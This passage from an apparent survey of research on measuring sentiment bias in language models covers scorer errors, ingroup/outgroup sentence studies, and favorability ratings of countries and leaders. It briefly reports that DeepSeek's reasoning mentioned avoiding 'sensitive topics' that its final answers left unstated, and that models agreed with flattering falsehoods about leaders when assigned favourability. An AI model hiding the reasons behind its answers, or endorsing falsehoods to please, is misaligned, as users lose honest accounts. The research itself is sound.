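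Guidetti and Ryan also asked each model each question only once, so they couldn't separate differences between groups from ordinary variation between answers. Even a reliable difference would have been ambiguous, because an admiring account of an Indigenous Australian entrepreneur may well mention dispossession, if only to explain what the person overcame, and this could lower its score. The researchers did not check how many of the low-scoring responses were admiring in this way, and they conclude that their results can't show that ChatGPT evaluates the groups differently.

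Correcting a falsehood can lower the score too. Suppose a user asks why Korsia poisoned a neighbour's reservoir, and the model replies, "That accusation is false, and there is no evidence that Korsia poisoned anything." The reply defends Korsia, but a scorer may well count words such as "false" and "poisoned" as negative. If a country attracts many false accusations, the model's corrections could therefore give it a low score.

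In *Measuring Algorithmic Partisanship via Zero-Shot Classification and Its Implications on Political Discourse*, Chen (2025) gave six models 300 political prompts, some of which contained false claims. Claude Opus had the most negative average sentiment, −0.172 on a scale from −1 to 1. Chen attributes this mainly to cautious replies and refusals when the model lacked the information to answer. Grim topics and corrections of false claims could also have lowered all six models' scores, but Chen did not measure their effects. The most positive model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.236 largely because of nationalistic replies to questions about China.

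Chen's overall bias score makes the confusion worse because it gives a 25% weight to the strength of a response's sentiment, whether positive or negative. A cautious reply that scores −0.6 adds 0.15 to the measured bias, which is a lot when the average total for Claude Opus was 0.238. A model could lower its bias score by sounding more cheerful when it declines to answer.

### Scorers that react to names and languages

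Of the 219 systems in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, 36 rated how positive a text was. They scored sentences such as "The conversation with Amanda was heartbreaking" with different first names. Twenty-nine consistently gave higher scores to sentences with European American names, four gave higher scores to those with African American names, and three showed no consistent difference. The usual gap was only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing a more accurate scorer would not have reliably avoided the gap, because most of the systems without a consistent difference did relatively poorly on ordinary tweets.

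Names associated with particular countries have similar effects. *A Study of Nationality Bias in Names and Perplexity* (Barriere and Cifuentes, 2024) replaced people's names in 8,891 English tweets with common names from 15 countries, then scored the results with classifiers from the same family as Chen's, built for tweets. Indian names increased the number of negative labels by 7.9%, British names by 5.4% and Polish names by 3.4%. The increase for British names is probably because the altered tweets read slightly unnaturally, so only the differences between countries are informative. With a related emotion classifier, Moroccan names increased the number of "anger" labels by 60%, compared with 2.7% for British names.

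The researchers suspect unfamiliarity is part of the cause. The sentiment classifier is built on a language model, and names that this model rated as more improbable tended to make the text score as less positive. The correlation was weak, about −0.14 on average. Still, a tester comparing Veldania with Korsia could find a small difference just because Korsian names are rarer in the classifier's training text.

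A word list can have this problem as well when a group's name is also an opinion word. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* also tested VADER on 1,508 pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention. In pairs about wealth, the stereotyped version scored 0.43 lower on average, largely because VADER treats "poor" as a negative word. The gap was 0.26 for disability and 0.16 for age. The overall average showed no significant difference despite these gaps, so testers need to check a scorer on the groups they plan to compare.

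Scoring text in several languages adds another source of error. Developers often train a classifier on English reviews and then use it in languages with few labelled examples. *Cross-lingual Transfer Can Worsen Bias in Sentiment Analysis* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ross and Lopez, 2023) compared this approach with training on reviews in the language itself, and found that training on English usually increased racial or gender bias.

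In *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, Żatuchin (2026) shows that sentiment results can depend heavily on the scorer when the language of the question changes. The study collected 12,933 answers to questions about 20 brands and their industries, in eight languages, from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity systems in spring 2026. A sentiment classifier labelled 36.5% of the English answers negative, compared with 0.7% of those in the other seven languages.

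Żatuchin used a statistical model to divide the variation in scores among its possible sources. The language of the question accounted for 26.5% of the variation and the brand for 1.5%. Most of the apparent effect of language depended on the English answers. Without them, language's share fell to 5.1%, but it stayed between 26.8% and 28% when any other language was left out.

The English answers may have been more critical, but the difference could also come from the classifier. Its developers had trained it to label sentiment in tweets from eight languages, and English was the only one of those that the study used. It also gave a score of exactly zero whenever "neutral" was its most probable label, which happened for 92% of the answers, so a small change in its probabilities can move an answer from 0 to −0.5. If the classifier were more likely to label an answer "neutral" in languages it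 had not been trained on, equally critical answers would look negative in English and neutral in Polish. Żatuchin had no human labels with which to test this.

Żatuchin carried out the study at Rankfor.AI and works for the company, which sells measurements of how AI systems present brands. Żatuchin therefore has a commercial interest in this kind of measurement. However, the published version is a correction that withdraws the earlier version's advice on how many repeated queries, prompts, providers and languages to pay for.

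### Better ways to score

The most direct improvement is to score sentiment towards the target rather than the sentiment of the whole text. Żatuchin's classifier was not given the target brand, so criticism of a competitor could lower the brand's score. A language model that is given the target, like the one Rahimzadeh and colleagues used, could score a rebuttal of a false accusation as favourable to Korsia.

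The target's name may itself affect the score, though. A tester can replace it with XYZ, as Sheng and colleagues did for their human raters, but other details may reveal the group. After Cheng and colleagues removed pronouns and explicit references to race and gender, a simple classifier could still distinguish GPT-4's descriptions of different groups with 96% accuracy.

Asking the scorer for a number is also safer than asking it for one of two labels. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) compared language models' judgements of sentiment with human ratings of the same texts. The models leaned towards negative relative to the human ratings when they had to choose between positive and negative, but showed no significant lean when they answered on a continuous scale.

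None of this removes the effect of subject matter. Guidetti and Ryan suggest using questions that are unlikely to bring up historical injustice, or recording which responses mention it and allowing for that in the analysis. Grouping responses by meaning before scoring them serves a similar purpose. But a model's choice of subject can itself be biased. If a model brings up the war whenever somebody asks about Korsian cooking, an analysis that compares only responses on the same subject will hide this bias from the tester.

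Using several scorers protects against the quirks of any one of them, unless the others share those quirks. *AccessEval* (2025), a test of bias about disability, combines VADER and the regard classifier with a language model that judges whether each response is relevant, complete, accurate and clear. *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (2025) used three language models to identify which group each of 100,800 generated debates stereotyped, and took the majority verdict. If three scorers choosing between two labels are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 89.6% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time when they all make the same errors. Language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors are unlikely to be independent.

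Human labels can expose shared errors. In *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation* (2020), researchers collected 7,200 human judgements of regard for 2,400 texts and found proportions similar to those from the 2019 classifier. But *ROBBIE* (2023), another study of bias in generated text, warns that paid raters may not recognise what harms a community they don't belong to. The regard guidelines also ask raters how most people would see the person, so raters can miss a text that only members of the group would find demeaning.

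Checks against human labels are often too small to reveal whether a scorer treats targets differently. *Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* checked 500 responses by hand across seven languages, four subjects and four models. That is between four and five responses for each combination, which is enough to estimate the overall error rate but not to compare error rates between combinations. A tester would need human labels for about 200 texts on each country to have a good chance of noticing that a scorer is right about 90% of texts on Veldania but only 80% of texts on Korsia.

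## How do models write about social groups, and what narrows the differences?

Prompts that name no group keep group names from swaying a sentiment scorer. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) had 56 language models complete sentences that began "We are" or "They are". The study later appeared in *Nature Computational Science*.

Social psychologists call the groups that people identify with ingroups and all other groups outgroups. People tend to favour their ingroup, even when an experimenter has divided them by something as trivial as which of two painters they prefer. Hu and colleagues asked whether text from language models follows the same pattern.

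### Completing "We are" and "They are"

The researchers collected about 1,000 usable sentences of each kind from every model, after discarding short and repetitive ones (usually 40% to 70% of the raw output). A classifier built on RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative.

They summarised the labels with two odds ratios, adjusted for sentence length and variety of vocabulary. The first, which they call ingroup solidarity, is above 1 when "We" sentences are positive more often than "They" sentences. The second, outgroup hostility, is above 1 when "They" sentences are negative more often than "We" sentences.

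Across the models, the odds ratio was 1.93 for solidarity and 2.15 for hostility. Hu and colleagues describe these sentences as 93% and 115% "more likely" to be positive and negative, respectively, which overstates the change in probability. If 40% of a model's "They" sentences are positive, a ratio of 1.93 means that 56% of its "We" sentences are. That is still a large gap. Only four of the 56 models showed no solidarity, and only six showed no hostility. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

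"Hostility" is a strong word for what the ratio measures, though. A "They are" sentence may be about shoes or tax advisers, and many companies begin descriptions of themselves with "We are". One model wrote "We are a group of talented young people", which sounds more like recruitment material than group loyalty. Hu and colleagues report that controlling for topic changed the results little, so topic probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But some of it may reflect how English speakers use the two pronouns.

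Human writing has the same gap. Hu and colleagues took "We are" and "They are" sentences from four large collections of web text used to train models, and found a solidarity of 1.68 and a hostility of 1.69. Of the 56 models, 44 were statistically indistinguishable from this human average on solidarity and 42 on hostility. The researchers conclude that models are about as biased as people.

However, the pooled figures for the models are somewhat higher than the human ones, and testing one model at a time could easily miss a difference of that size. With 1,000 sentences of each kind, a standard test is likely to detect a difference only if the model's ratio is at least a fifth above the human figure. The data are therefore compatible with models modestly amplifying the human bias.

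### Removing sentences from the training text

Hu and colleagues tested whether training text produces the gap by fine-tuning several small models (training them further) on tweets by US Republicans and Democrats. Average solidarity rose from 1.86 to 4.61, and hostility from 1.82 to 6.50.

They then removed half or all of the positive sentences about "us", the negative sentences about "them", or both from the tweets, and fine-tuned the smallest version of GPT-2 on each edited set. Removing half made little difference. Removing every sentence of one kind reduced the biases further, and removing every sentence of both kinds brought them down to about the level of the original GPT-2 or below it, with solidarity falling almost to 1.

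This is good evidence that the sentiment of the training text drives the sentiment of the output. The researchers used VADER to choose which sentences to remove and the RoBERTa classifier to label the output, so the result doesn't depend on using the same scorer for both steps. Removing half had only a weak effect, so a filter that misses many of the relevant sentences may achieve little.

The filter is less convincing as a remedy. Most of the bias it prevented would have come from the partisan tweets. It also deletes text by tone, so it would remove fair criticism of another group along with insults. Hu and colleagues did not report whether the filtered models became worse at anything else.

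### Real conversations and Chinese models

Completing "We are" is an odd task, so Hu and colleagues also looked for such sentences in two public collections of real chats. WildChat contains ChatGPT conversations from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 period, and LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models.

| Who wrote the sentences | Solidarity | Hostility |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, in WildChat | 1.71 | 1.40 |
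| Users, in WildChat | 2.17 | 2.20 |
| Models, in LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1.92 | 1.78 |
| Users, in LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1.55 | 3.08 |

Chatbots therefore produce the pattern in ordinary use, but with less hostility than their users. These figures depend partly on what people ask for, though. Someone who requests a press release will get sentences such as "We are delighted to announce", whose positive tone comes from the request rather than from a bias in the model.

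*Probing Social Identity Bias in Chinese LLMs with Gendered Pronouns* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to ten Chinese models and collected 297,600 responses. Three scorers voted on each response, and the result matched human labels for 83.5% of 200 sentences. Nearly all the odds ratios were above 1, but many were only between 1.0 and 1.2. If 40% of the "They" sentences are positive, a solidarity odds ratio of 1.2 means that 44% of the "We" sentences are. This gap is much smaller than the one in the English study, although the prompts and scorers also differed.

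Liu and colleagues then added 240 social groups to the prompts, in the form "As X, we are" or "As X, they are". With the base version of Qwen3-8B, the ratios were typically above 1.4 for groups defined by gender, race or nationality, and close to 1 or below it for ethnicity and level of education. An average over all 240 groups would hide this variation.

Their results for Chinese conversations in WildChat differed from those for English. Users' sentences had ratios near 1, while ChatGPT's had ratios about twice as high. This is weak evidence of amplification, because the sample was small (4,079 interactions) and people who ask a chatbot to write something may themselves produce few "we" sentences of the kind they request. Liu and colleagues treat the result as exploratory.

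### Political personas

In *Us-vs-Them bias in Large Language Models*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on five newer models: GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-3.1, Gemma 2, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1. They had GPT-4.1 rate each sentence from 0 to 100 for favouritism towards the ingroup or hostility towards the outgroup, instead of counting positive and negative sentences. Its ratings differed from human ratings by 12.6 points on average.

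GPT-4.1's sentences scored 84.8 for solidarity and 45.2 for hostility, while Llama 3.1's scored 53.1 and 63.6. These scores are a poor basis for ranking the models because GPT-4.1 judged its own text as well as its competitors', and using more sentences would not remove any systematic error in its ratings. A separate check supports the overall pattern. On a word list that rates happiness from 1 to 9, the "We" text averaged 0.47 higher than the "They" text.

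The researchers then told each model to consider itself a conservative or a liberal in US politics. GPT-4.1's hostility score rose from 45.2 to 68.6 with the liberal persona and to 87.2 with the conservative one. The conservative persona was also more hostile in Llama 3.1 (94.7 against 91.4), Grok 3 (82.3 against 73.4) and DeepSeek-3.1 (76.8 against 69.7). The liberal persona's solidarity score was usually similar or higher. When Prama and colleagues asked the personas to write about the opposing party, hostility rose by a further 9.1% for liberals and 7.7% for conservatives, on average.

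The higher scores show how models portray conservatives and liberals when asked to write as them. They don't reveal a hidden attitude in the model, because the prompts asked for partisan text. The study did not compare the sentences with what real conservatives and liberals write, so its results don't establish whether the portrayal is accurate or a caricature.

### Describing groups to different readers

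A model may also change its tone to suit the reader. Companies that build on a chatbot usually place a system prompt ahead of the conversation, a set of instructions that users normally can't see and that may include facts about them. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) tested whether it matters if the model learns a user's identity from the system prompt or from the user's message.

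The researchers chose 50 groups defined by race, politics, religion, union membership, health, and sex or sexual orientation. Each model wrote a 200-word description of every group for each of the 50 groups as an audience, giving 2,500 descriptions for each position of the label. The researchers used six models from 2024, all since replaced.

Write *s*ᵢⱼ for the negative sentiment of the description of group *j* when the reader belongs to group *i*. The bias for group *j* is the gap between its worst and best treatment across readers:

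*B*ⱼ = maxᵢ *s*ᵢⱼ − minᵢ *s*ᵢⱼ

The overall bias is the average of *B*ⱼ over the 50 groups. Suppose a model's description of centrists has a negative score of 0.05 when the reader is a centrist, 0.10 when the reader is a Buddhist and 0.70 when the reader is a socialist. If these were the only three readers, *B*ⱼ would be 0.65.

Unlike the Wasserstein distance, this measure keeps the target the same and changes the reader, so a model that was equally harsh about centrists to everyone would score zero. It also depends on the gap between the highest and lowest of 50 scores, which random variation widens. If the scores varied at random with a standard deviation of 0.05, the gap would still average about 0.22. Comparing the gaps for two positions of the label is safer than interpreting either gap alone, since chance inflates both.

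The table shows how much higher the bias was when the label was in the system prompt:

| Company | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o) | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet) | 0.227 | 0.335 |
| Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, Pro) | 0.062 | 0.197 |

The texts behind these numbers could be very different. When told in the system prompt that the reader was a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo". When told the reader was a nationalist, it wrote that they "lack the courage and conviction to take a firm stand". When the readers instead stated their politics in the user message, both got nearly the same bland account of centrists as people who draw on ideas from left and right.

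But the two conditions differed in more than position. In the user message, the reader only stated an identity, as in "I am a socialist". The system prompt also included an instruction to answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". A model could reasonably take that as an instruction to write from a socialist's point of view, and some models even wrote as if they belonged to the group. The extra instruction may account for much of the effect, but the experiment can't show how much. A fairer test would include the instruction in both positions or in neither.

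The same problem affects Neumann and colleagues' second experiment, in which models ranked four cases by priority in scenarios such as organ transplants. For five of the six models, labels in the system prompt moved the rankings further from the unlabelled baseline than labels in the user message did.

Newer evidence suggests that models do adapt to readers without such an instruction, at least in their stance. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) tested ten models by putting a short biography of the user before questions from national election surveys. Calling the user a liberal moved every model with enough data towards liberal answers, and calling the user a conservative moved every model the other way. Stated ideology affected the answers much more than race, gender, age or education. Tests that don't tell the model who is asking would miss this variation.

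### Mirroring or amplifying

Telling whether models reproduce or exaggerate people's sentiments requires human data for comparison. In *Are Social Sentiments Inherent in LLMs?*, Tanaka, Sasano and Takeda (2024) asked five models from 2023 questions such as "Do French people like Thai people?" and "How do French people view Thai people?", using twelve wordings and collecting three answers to each. They scored the answers' sentiment with VADER and correlated the average scores with opinion polls of how the groups felt about each other.

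| Model | Nationalities (42 pairs) | Religions (36 pairs) | Races (12 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.41 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

All the correlations are positive, and those for nationalities are unlikely to be due to chance. None of the correlations for race reaches the usual 5% significance threshold, because there are only 12 pairs. The results for religion vary a lot between models, and GPT-4 did worse there than much weaker systems.

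These questions ask how one group feels about another. A model that correctly reports a poor opinion shows knowledge of the world, and its own descriptions of either group might be fair. A correlation also can't detect amplification. Suppose a poll finds that three countries are liked by 40%, 50% and 60% of people, and a model's answers imply 10%, 50% and 90%. The correlation is 1, even though the gap between the top and bottom countries is four times as wide in the model's answers.

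Religion also stood out in a newer forced-choice test, which Sun (2026) built from 12,000 Reddit posts in English, Spanish, French and German for *From Language to Country to Valence*. All six models made more lopsided choices for religion than for race or gender in every language. Because the models had to pick an answer, the test can't show how they would write about a religion unprompted.

Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, directly compared the size of the differences, using Wikipedia as the standard. They gave models the opening words of Wikipedia sentences about people, such as "Jacob Zachar is an American actor whose", and compared the sentiment of the completions with that of the original text. They trained nine small models for the study, one for each combination of three designs and three sets of training text. Two of the sets came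 from the general web, and the third, HC4, was mainly medical and scientific literature.

Sentiment in Wikipedia's text itself differed between groups. About 12.6% of samples about Hispanic and Latino Americans were negative, while 44.3% of samples about Asian Americans were positive, the highest positive share for any ethnic group. Of the samples about men, 4.4% were negative, compared with 2.9% of those about women.

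Most models produced less negative text about Hispanic and Latino Americans than Wikipedia did, which narrowed a difference between ethnic groups. Wikipedia's text about Asian Americans was already highly positive, and models trained on web text generally kept or increased that positive share, so this difference persisted or grew. Most models' text about both sexes was also less neutral and more positive than Wikipedia's, often with a larger shift for women. The HC4 models' text was more neutral about ethnic groups, especially European Americans, and did not differ significantly from Wikipedia's for either sex.

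So the same model can reduce one difference and enlarge another. "Amplify" may also be the wrong word, because Wikipedia is not the text these models learned from. A model trained on medical papers may sound more neutral than Wikipedia because medical papers do. Hu and colleagues' baseline is better here because it came from collections that developers use for training, though not always from the exact text each model was trained on.

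The nine models had between 124 million and 179 million parameters, far fewer than any current chatbot has. Maslenkova and colleagues expect some of these sensitivities to weaken in larger models but did not test that.

### How well the remedies work

The most common remedy is instruction tuning, which nearly every chatbot already receives. When Hu and colleagues compared base models with instruction-tuned models of the same size, the tuned models showed significantly less hostility but not significantly less solidarity. Training against rude or harmful answers might well have this effect, since positive text about "us" rarely looks harmful.

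In the Chinese study, Liu and colleagues also measured toxicity with Perspective API, an automatic scorer that rates from 0 to 1 how rude or disrespectful a comment is. "They" sentences scored roughly 0.01 to 0.04 higher than "We" sentences, and this gap often persisted in instruction-tuned models whose sentiment gap had narrowed. Written Chinese also has a separate "they" for groups of women, and in several models, mainly base ones, sentences with this form had higher toxicity scores than those with the ordinary form. These differences are small, but they suggest that instruction tuning can narrow the sentiment gap without removing all the other differences in how models write about groups.

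Prama and colleagues designed Ingroup-Outgroup Neutralization (ION) specifically to reduce this bias. They started with 3,000 "We are" and "They are" sentences that GPT-4.1 had rated as biased, and collected two moral judgements of each sentence, one slanted and one balanced. They fine-tuned models to give the balanced judgement, then trained them with direct preference optimisation to make the balanced judgement more probable and the slanted one less probable.

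The results without a political persona, on the scale from 0 to 100, were:

| Model | Solidarity before and after | Hostility before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 64.1 → 22.6 | 75.4 → 18.4 |
| GPT-2 | 68.7 → 21.4 | 65.7 → 24.7 |
| Gemma 2 | 64.5 → 20.0 | 56.7 → 27.3 |

The paper's headline cut of "up to 69%" matches the largest fall in solidarity. Llama 2's hostility fell further, by 76%. Showing a model one to three worked examples in the prompt, without training, lowered the scores by at most 22%. The bias also fell for both political personas.

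These effects are large, but GPT-4.1 selected the training sentences, helped produce the judgements and scored the results, so the models may partly have learned to write in a way that GPT-4.1 rates as balanced. The word list could have provided an independent check. Prama and colleagues report that the happiness gap between "We" and "They" text fell from 0.47 to 0.05, but they also report 0.47 for the five larger models, none of which received the training, so the two figures may not compare the same models before and after training.

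The models' topics also seem to have changed. After the training, the words that distinguished "We" text included "family-owned" and "services". This resembles the effect of Huang and colleagues' training penalties, which lowered bias partly by making the text less relevant to its prompt. Prama and colleagues report that ION preserved the consistency and diversity of the writing. They did not test whether the models still performed ordinary tasks as well or had become fairer to any named group outside US politics.

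In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, the same group (Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) later looked for the source of the bias inside four models. They ranked the connections between each model's parts by how much each connection affected the sentiment gap between "We" and "They", then replaced the signals on the top 1% with signals from an altered prompt. The measured bias fell by 3% in the smallest GPT-2 and by 36% in Llama 3 8B, compared with 2% and 10% when they did this to the same number of randomly chosen connections. But the models also got worse at judging grammar, choosing sensible continuations and predicting ordinary text, so the researchers present this as a way to study the bias, not as a remedy.

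ION changed some models internally much more than others. In the smallest GPT-2, 98% of the 300 most important connections were the same before and after training. In Llama 3 8B, none of the 300 that mattered most for "We" text remained in the top 300. A large internal change is weak evidence that a remedy has worked, because fine-tuning Llama 2 on the works of Shakespeare, which has nothing to do with the bias, left only 2% of the "We" connections in place.

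A developer could also choose training text that leads to more even sentiment. Prama and colleagues found much lower scores for OLMoE, an open model (20.0 for solidarity and 12.7 for hostility), and attributed them to the absence of social media in its training text. This explanation is a guess based on one model. OLMoE's training text included a large web collection, and Hu and colleagues found the usual gap in all four web collections they examined.

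Choosing among Maslenkova and colleagues' models by the evenness of their sentiment would favor those most inclined to overprescribe painkillers when a patient's ethnicity is given. Judged by sentiment, HC4 looks like the best of their three training sets. The researchers also gave the models medical cases involving pain, with or without the patient's ethnicity, and compared how probable each model made various painkillers. They counted the drugs that became significantly more probable when the case named an ethnicity and subtracted those that became less probable. The HC4 models scored highest on this measure, though it ignores the size of each change and so can't be used to estimate how many prescriptions would be affected. The Llama-style model trained on HC4 made every opioid in the test more probable for patients described as American Indian or Alaska Native, and for those described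 as Middle Eastern or North African.

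## How can a model be made to state its sentiment as a label?

A tester can ask the model directly for a sentiment label. Labels are easy to count, whereas free text must first go through a sentiment classifier, which can make errors such as misreading a sympathetic paragraph about a war. However, a direct question reveals what the tester is measuring. Developers can train a chatbot to answer "What do you think of Korsia?" blandly without changing how it writes about Korsia's capital.

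### Four ways to ask

| Format | Example prompt |
|---|---|
| Three-way label | "What is your sentiment towards Korsia? Answer with one word: positive, neutral or negative." |
| Five-point rating | "How favourable is your opinion of Korsia, from 1 (very unfavourable) to 5 (very favourable)? Reply with the number only." |
| Choice between two targets | "Which country do you view more favourably, Korsia or Veldania? Reply with one name." |
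| Two stages | "Tell me about Korsia." Then, in a new conversation: "How does this text portray Korsia, from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive)?" |

The three-way label is the simplest and coarsest format. If a model answers "neutral" for both countries every time, the tester can't tell whether it leans towards either. A rating records how strong the sentiment is as well as its direction.

Asking a model to choose between two targets can reveal a very slight preference. A model whose ratings average 3.1 for Veldania and 3.0 for Korsia might choose Veldania every time. But the choice doesn't show whether the model would rate both countries high or both low. It also takes more questions, since ten countries make 45 pairs, and each pair should be asked about in both orders in case the model tends to pick the first name. That makes 90 questions, compared with ten for ratings.

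The two-stage method keeps some of the advantages of free text. The first request resembles one an ordinary user might send and doesn't mention sentiment. The rating comes later, in a separate conversation, so it can't influence the description.

All of these prompts are about the target in general. Asking a model to label a supplied sentence, such as the one about Korsia's late budget, is a different test because the sentence provides the evidence for the label.

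### Restricting the answer

A chatbot asked for one word may instead write a paragraph about why the question is complicated. To avoid this, testers often instruct the model to answer in JSON, a plain-text format that names each value, as in `{"rating": 3}`. A program can then read the value without interpreting prose, but the model may not follow the instruction.

Constrained decoding enforces the format. Before each token, the software sets to zero the probability of every token that would break the format, then picks from the rest. A model restricted to "positive", "neutral" and "negative" will always return one of them, even if it would otherwise have refused.

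A tester who can see the model's token probabilities can score its sentiment without generating an answer. Suppose the next token after "Answer:" is "positive" with probability 0.12, "neutral" with 0.30 and "negative" with 0.18. The other 0.40 belongs to tokens outside the list, most of which would begin a refusal. Dividing the three label probabilities by their total of 0.60 gives 20%, 50% and 30%, and subtracting the negative share from the positive share gives a score of −0.10. Constrained decoding at temperature 0 would return "neutral" every time and miss the negative lean. The score leaves out the 0.40, so the tester should report that as well. Many commercial services reveal few or none of these probabilities, so the method works best with open models.

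The tester also needs a rule for refusals. Suppose that 100 requests about Korsia produce 10 positive labels, 10 neutral, 20 negative and 60 refusals. If the tester leaves the refusals out, the negative share exceeds the positive share by 25 percentage points. If the tester counts them as neutral, the difference is 10 points. Either rule can mislead when a model refuses far more often for one country than for another, so the results should include the refusal rate for each target.

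### Rating countries and leaders

Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025), in *Do language models favor their home countries?*, collected five-point ratings from models by DeepSeek in China, Mistral in France, and OpenAI and xAI in the United States. They call the OpenAI model GPT-4o-mini in one place and GPT-4o in others. Newer models have since replaced all four. They told each model to answer as "a political respondent", then asked three questions about each of ten countries, territories and international organisations, and seven about each of six leaders. The model had to return all 72 ratings in one JSON object, with no explanation. The prompt is in the appendix *Full prompt for favorability*.

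The researchers ran the survey over three days in March 2025 and collected between 1,200 (DeepSeek) and 10,000 (Mistral) responses per model. In English, all four models rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy favourably overall, and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump unfavourably. Three of them also rated Xi Jinping unfavourably, while DeepSeek's model rated him favourably on domestic policy and international relations and slightly unfavourably on human rights.

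Whether DeepSeek's model favours its home country depends on the comparison. It rated Xi and China higher than the Western models did, but it rated Macron above Xi, and Taiwan and Japan above China. Mistral's model showed no home advantage, rating Macron no higher than the other models did.

Most differences between the models' country ratings were statistically significant, but they may still be small. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, 1,200 responses per model are enough to make a gap of about 0.05 points significant. Repeating one prompt also doesn't test how the ratings would change with different wording. Changing the temperature moved average ratings by up to 0.6 points. Chang and colleagues consider this small, but it is 15% of the distance from 1 to 5.

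A rating may also reflect a rule about what the model should say. When the researchers asked DeepSeek's model to rate Xi and explain why, its intermediate reasoning routinely mentioned avoiding "sensitive topics" such as Taiwan and Xinjiang, although its final answers did not mention these topics.

Chang and colleagues also tested whether favourability affects agreement with false claims. They assigned two of the models a level of favourability towards a leader, from 1 to 5, and then asked how much the models agreed with claims such as that Putin rides bears. Higher assigned favourability increased agreement with flattering falsehoods. Lower favourability usually increased agreement with hostile ones, but the effect was much weaker in the OpenAI model and absent in DeepSeek's for claims about Macron and Xi. The results show that the models can play an admirer consistently, but because the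 researchers assigned the ratings, they don't show that a model's own rating of Macron predicts which falsehoods about him it will accept.

### FavScore: 39 questions about each leader

*Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models from 2024 and 2025 about the leaders of 197 countries, in English and Mandarin. It adapted 39 questions from opinion polls. Seventeen concern traits such as honesty, ten concern policies, and the rest cover general approval, the feelings a leader evokes and the country's outlook. The model had to return JSON containing its reasoning and then one of four answers, none of them neutral: strongly disapprove, disapprove, approve or strongly approve.

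The researchers number the answers from 1 to 4 and convert each number *x* with the formula

*s* = (*x* − 2.5) / 1.5

which gives −1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1. A leader's FavScore is the average over the 39 questions. If a model uses only the two milder answers, its scores can't go beyond 0.33 in either direction, so small differences can represent many changed answers. For such a model, a score of 0.05 means that it approved 57.5% of the time, and a score of 0.20 means that it approved 80% of the time.

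The average scores for leaders of authoritarian and democratic countries were:

| Model | Authoritarian, English | Democratic, English | Authoritarian, Mandarin | Democratic, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.09 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.15 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Grok 3 Beta | −0.05 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.24 |
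| DeepSeek V3 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.08 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.21 | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

Every model rated authoritarian leaders more favorably in Mandarin than in English, and most rated democratic leaders more favorably too. Averaged over the eight models, authoritarian leaders gained 0.17 and democratic leaders 0.10, so about three-fifths of the authoritarian leaders' gain was common to both groups and the rest narrowed the gap between them. The Wasserstein distance between the groups' scores shrank significantly for five models and grew slightly for Grok 3 Beta.

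The researchers found a similar shift in a task with no rating scale. They asked the models to name role models of 222 nationalities, and 36% of the political figures named in English were authoritarian, compared with 42% in Mandarin. The shift in FavScore is therefore unlikely to come only from how the models use the rating scale in each language.

The group averages need some care to interpret. The researchers grouped leaders by their country's political system, using a database that classes Ukraine as an electoral autocracy. Zelenskyy, who was among the five highest-rated leaders for four of the models in English, therefore raises the authoritarian average. Some questions also measure something other than approval, since a model can agree that a dictator "can get things done" without approving of the dictator's actions.

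The choice of questions may change which leader a model rates higher. DeepSeek V3's five highest FavScores in English included Xi's but not Macron's. In Chang and colleagues' survey, DeepSeek's model rated Macron higher than Xi.

Refusals make some of the scores hard to interpret. Piedrahita and colleagues counted any response without valid JSON as a refusal and left it out of the average. Grok 3 Beta failed to return valid JSON for 68.5% of the Mandarin questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so for about a third of the questions in each language.

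The researchers also had Gemini 2.5 Flash read a sample of the explanations that came with valid labels, meaning one of the four permitted answers. For Claude in Mandarin, 24% of these explanations rejected the question and 43% hedged. Together, these figures imply that Claude gave a valid label with an explanation that answered directly for only about 22% of the Mandarin questions.

Piedrahita and colleagues argue that leaving out refusals is unlikely to have biased the results, because in models with many refusals, these were split about evenly between democratic and authoritarian leaders. But refusals can also depend on what the answer would have been. In English, Claude gave valid answers to 33 to 39 questions about each of its five lowest-rated leaders, but only 16 to 26 about each of its five highest-rated, including 16 about Narendra Modi.

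Such a pattern could inflate a score. For example, a leader with 19 mild approvals and 20 mild disapprovals has a FavScore of −0.01. If the model refuses ten of the questions it would have answered with "disapprove", the score rises to 0.10, a change as large as the average gain for democratic leaders in Mandarin.

### Describing first and rating afterwards

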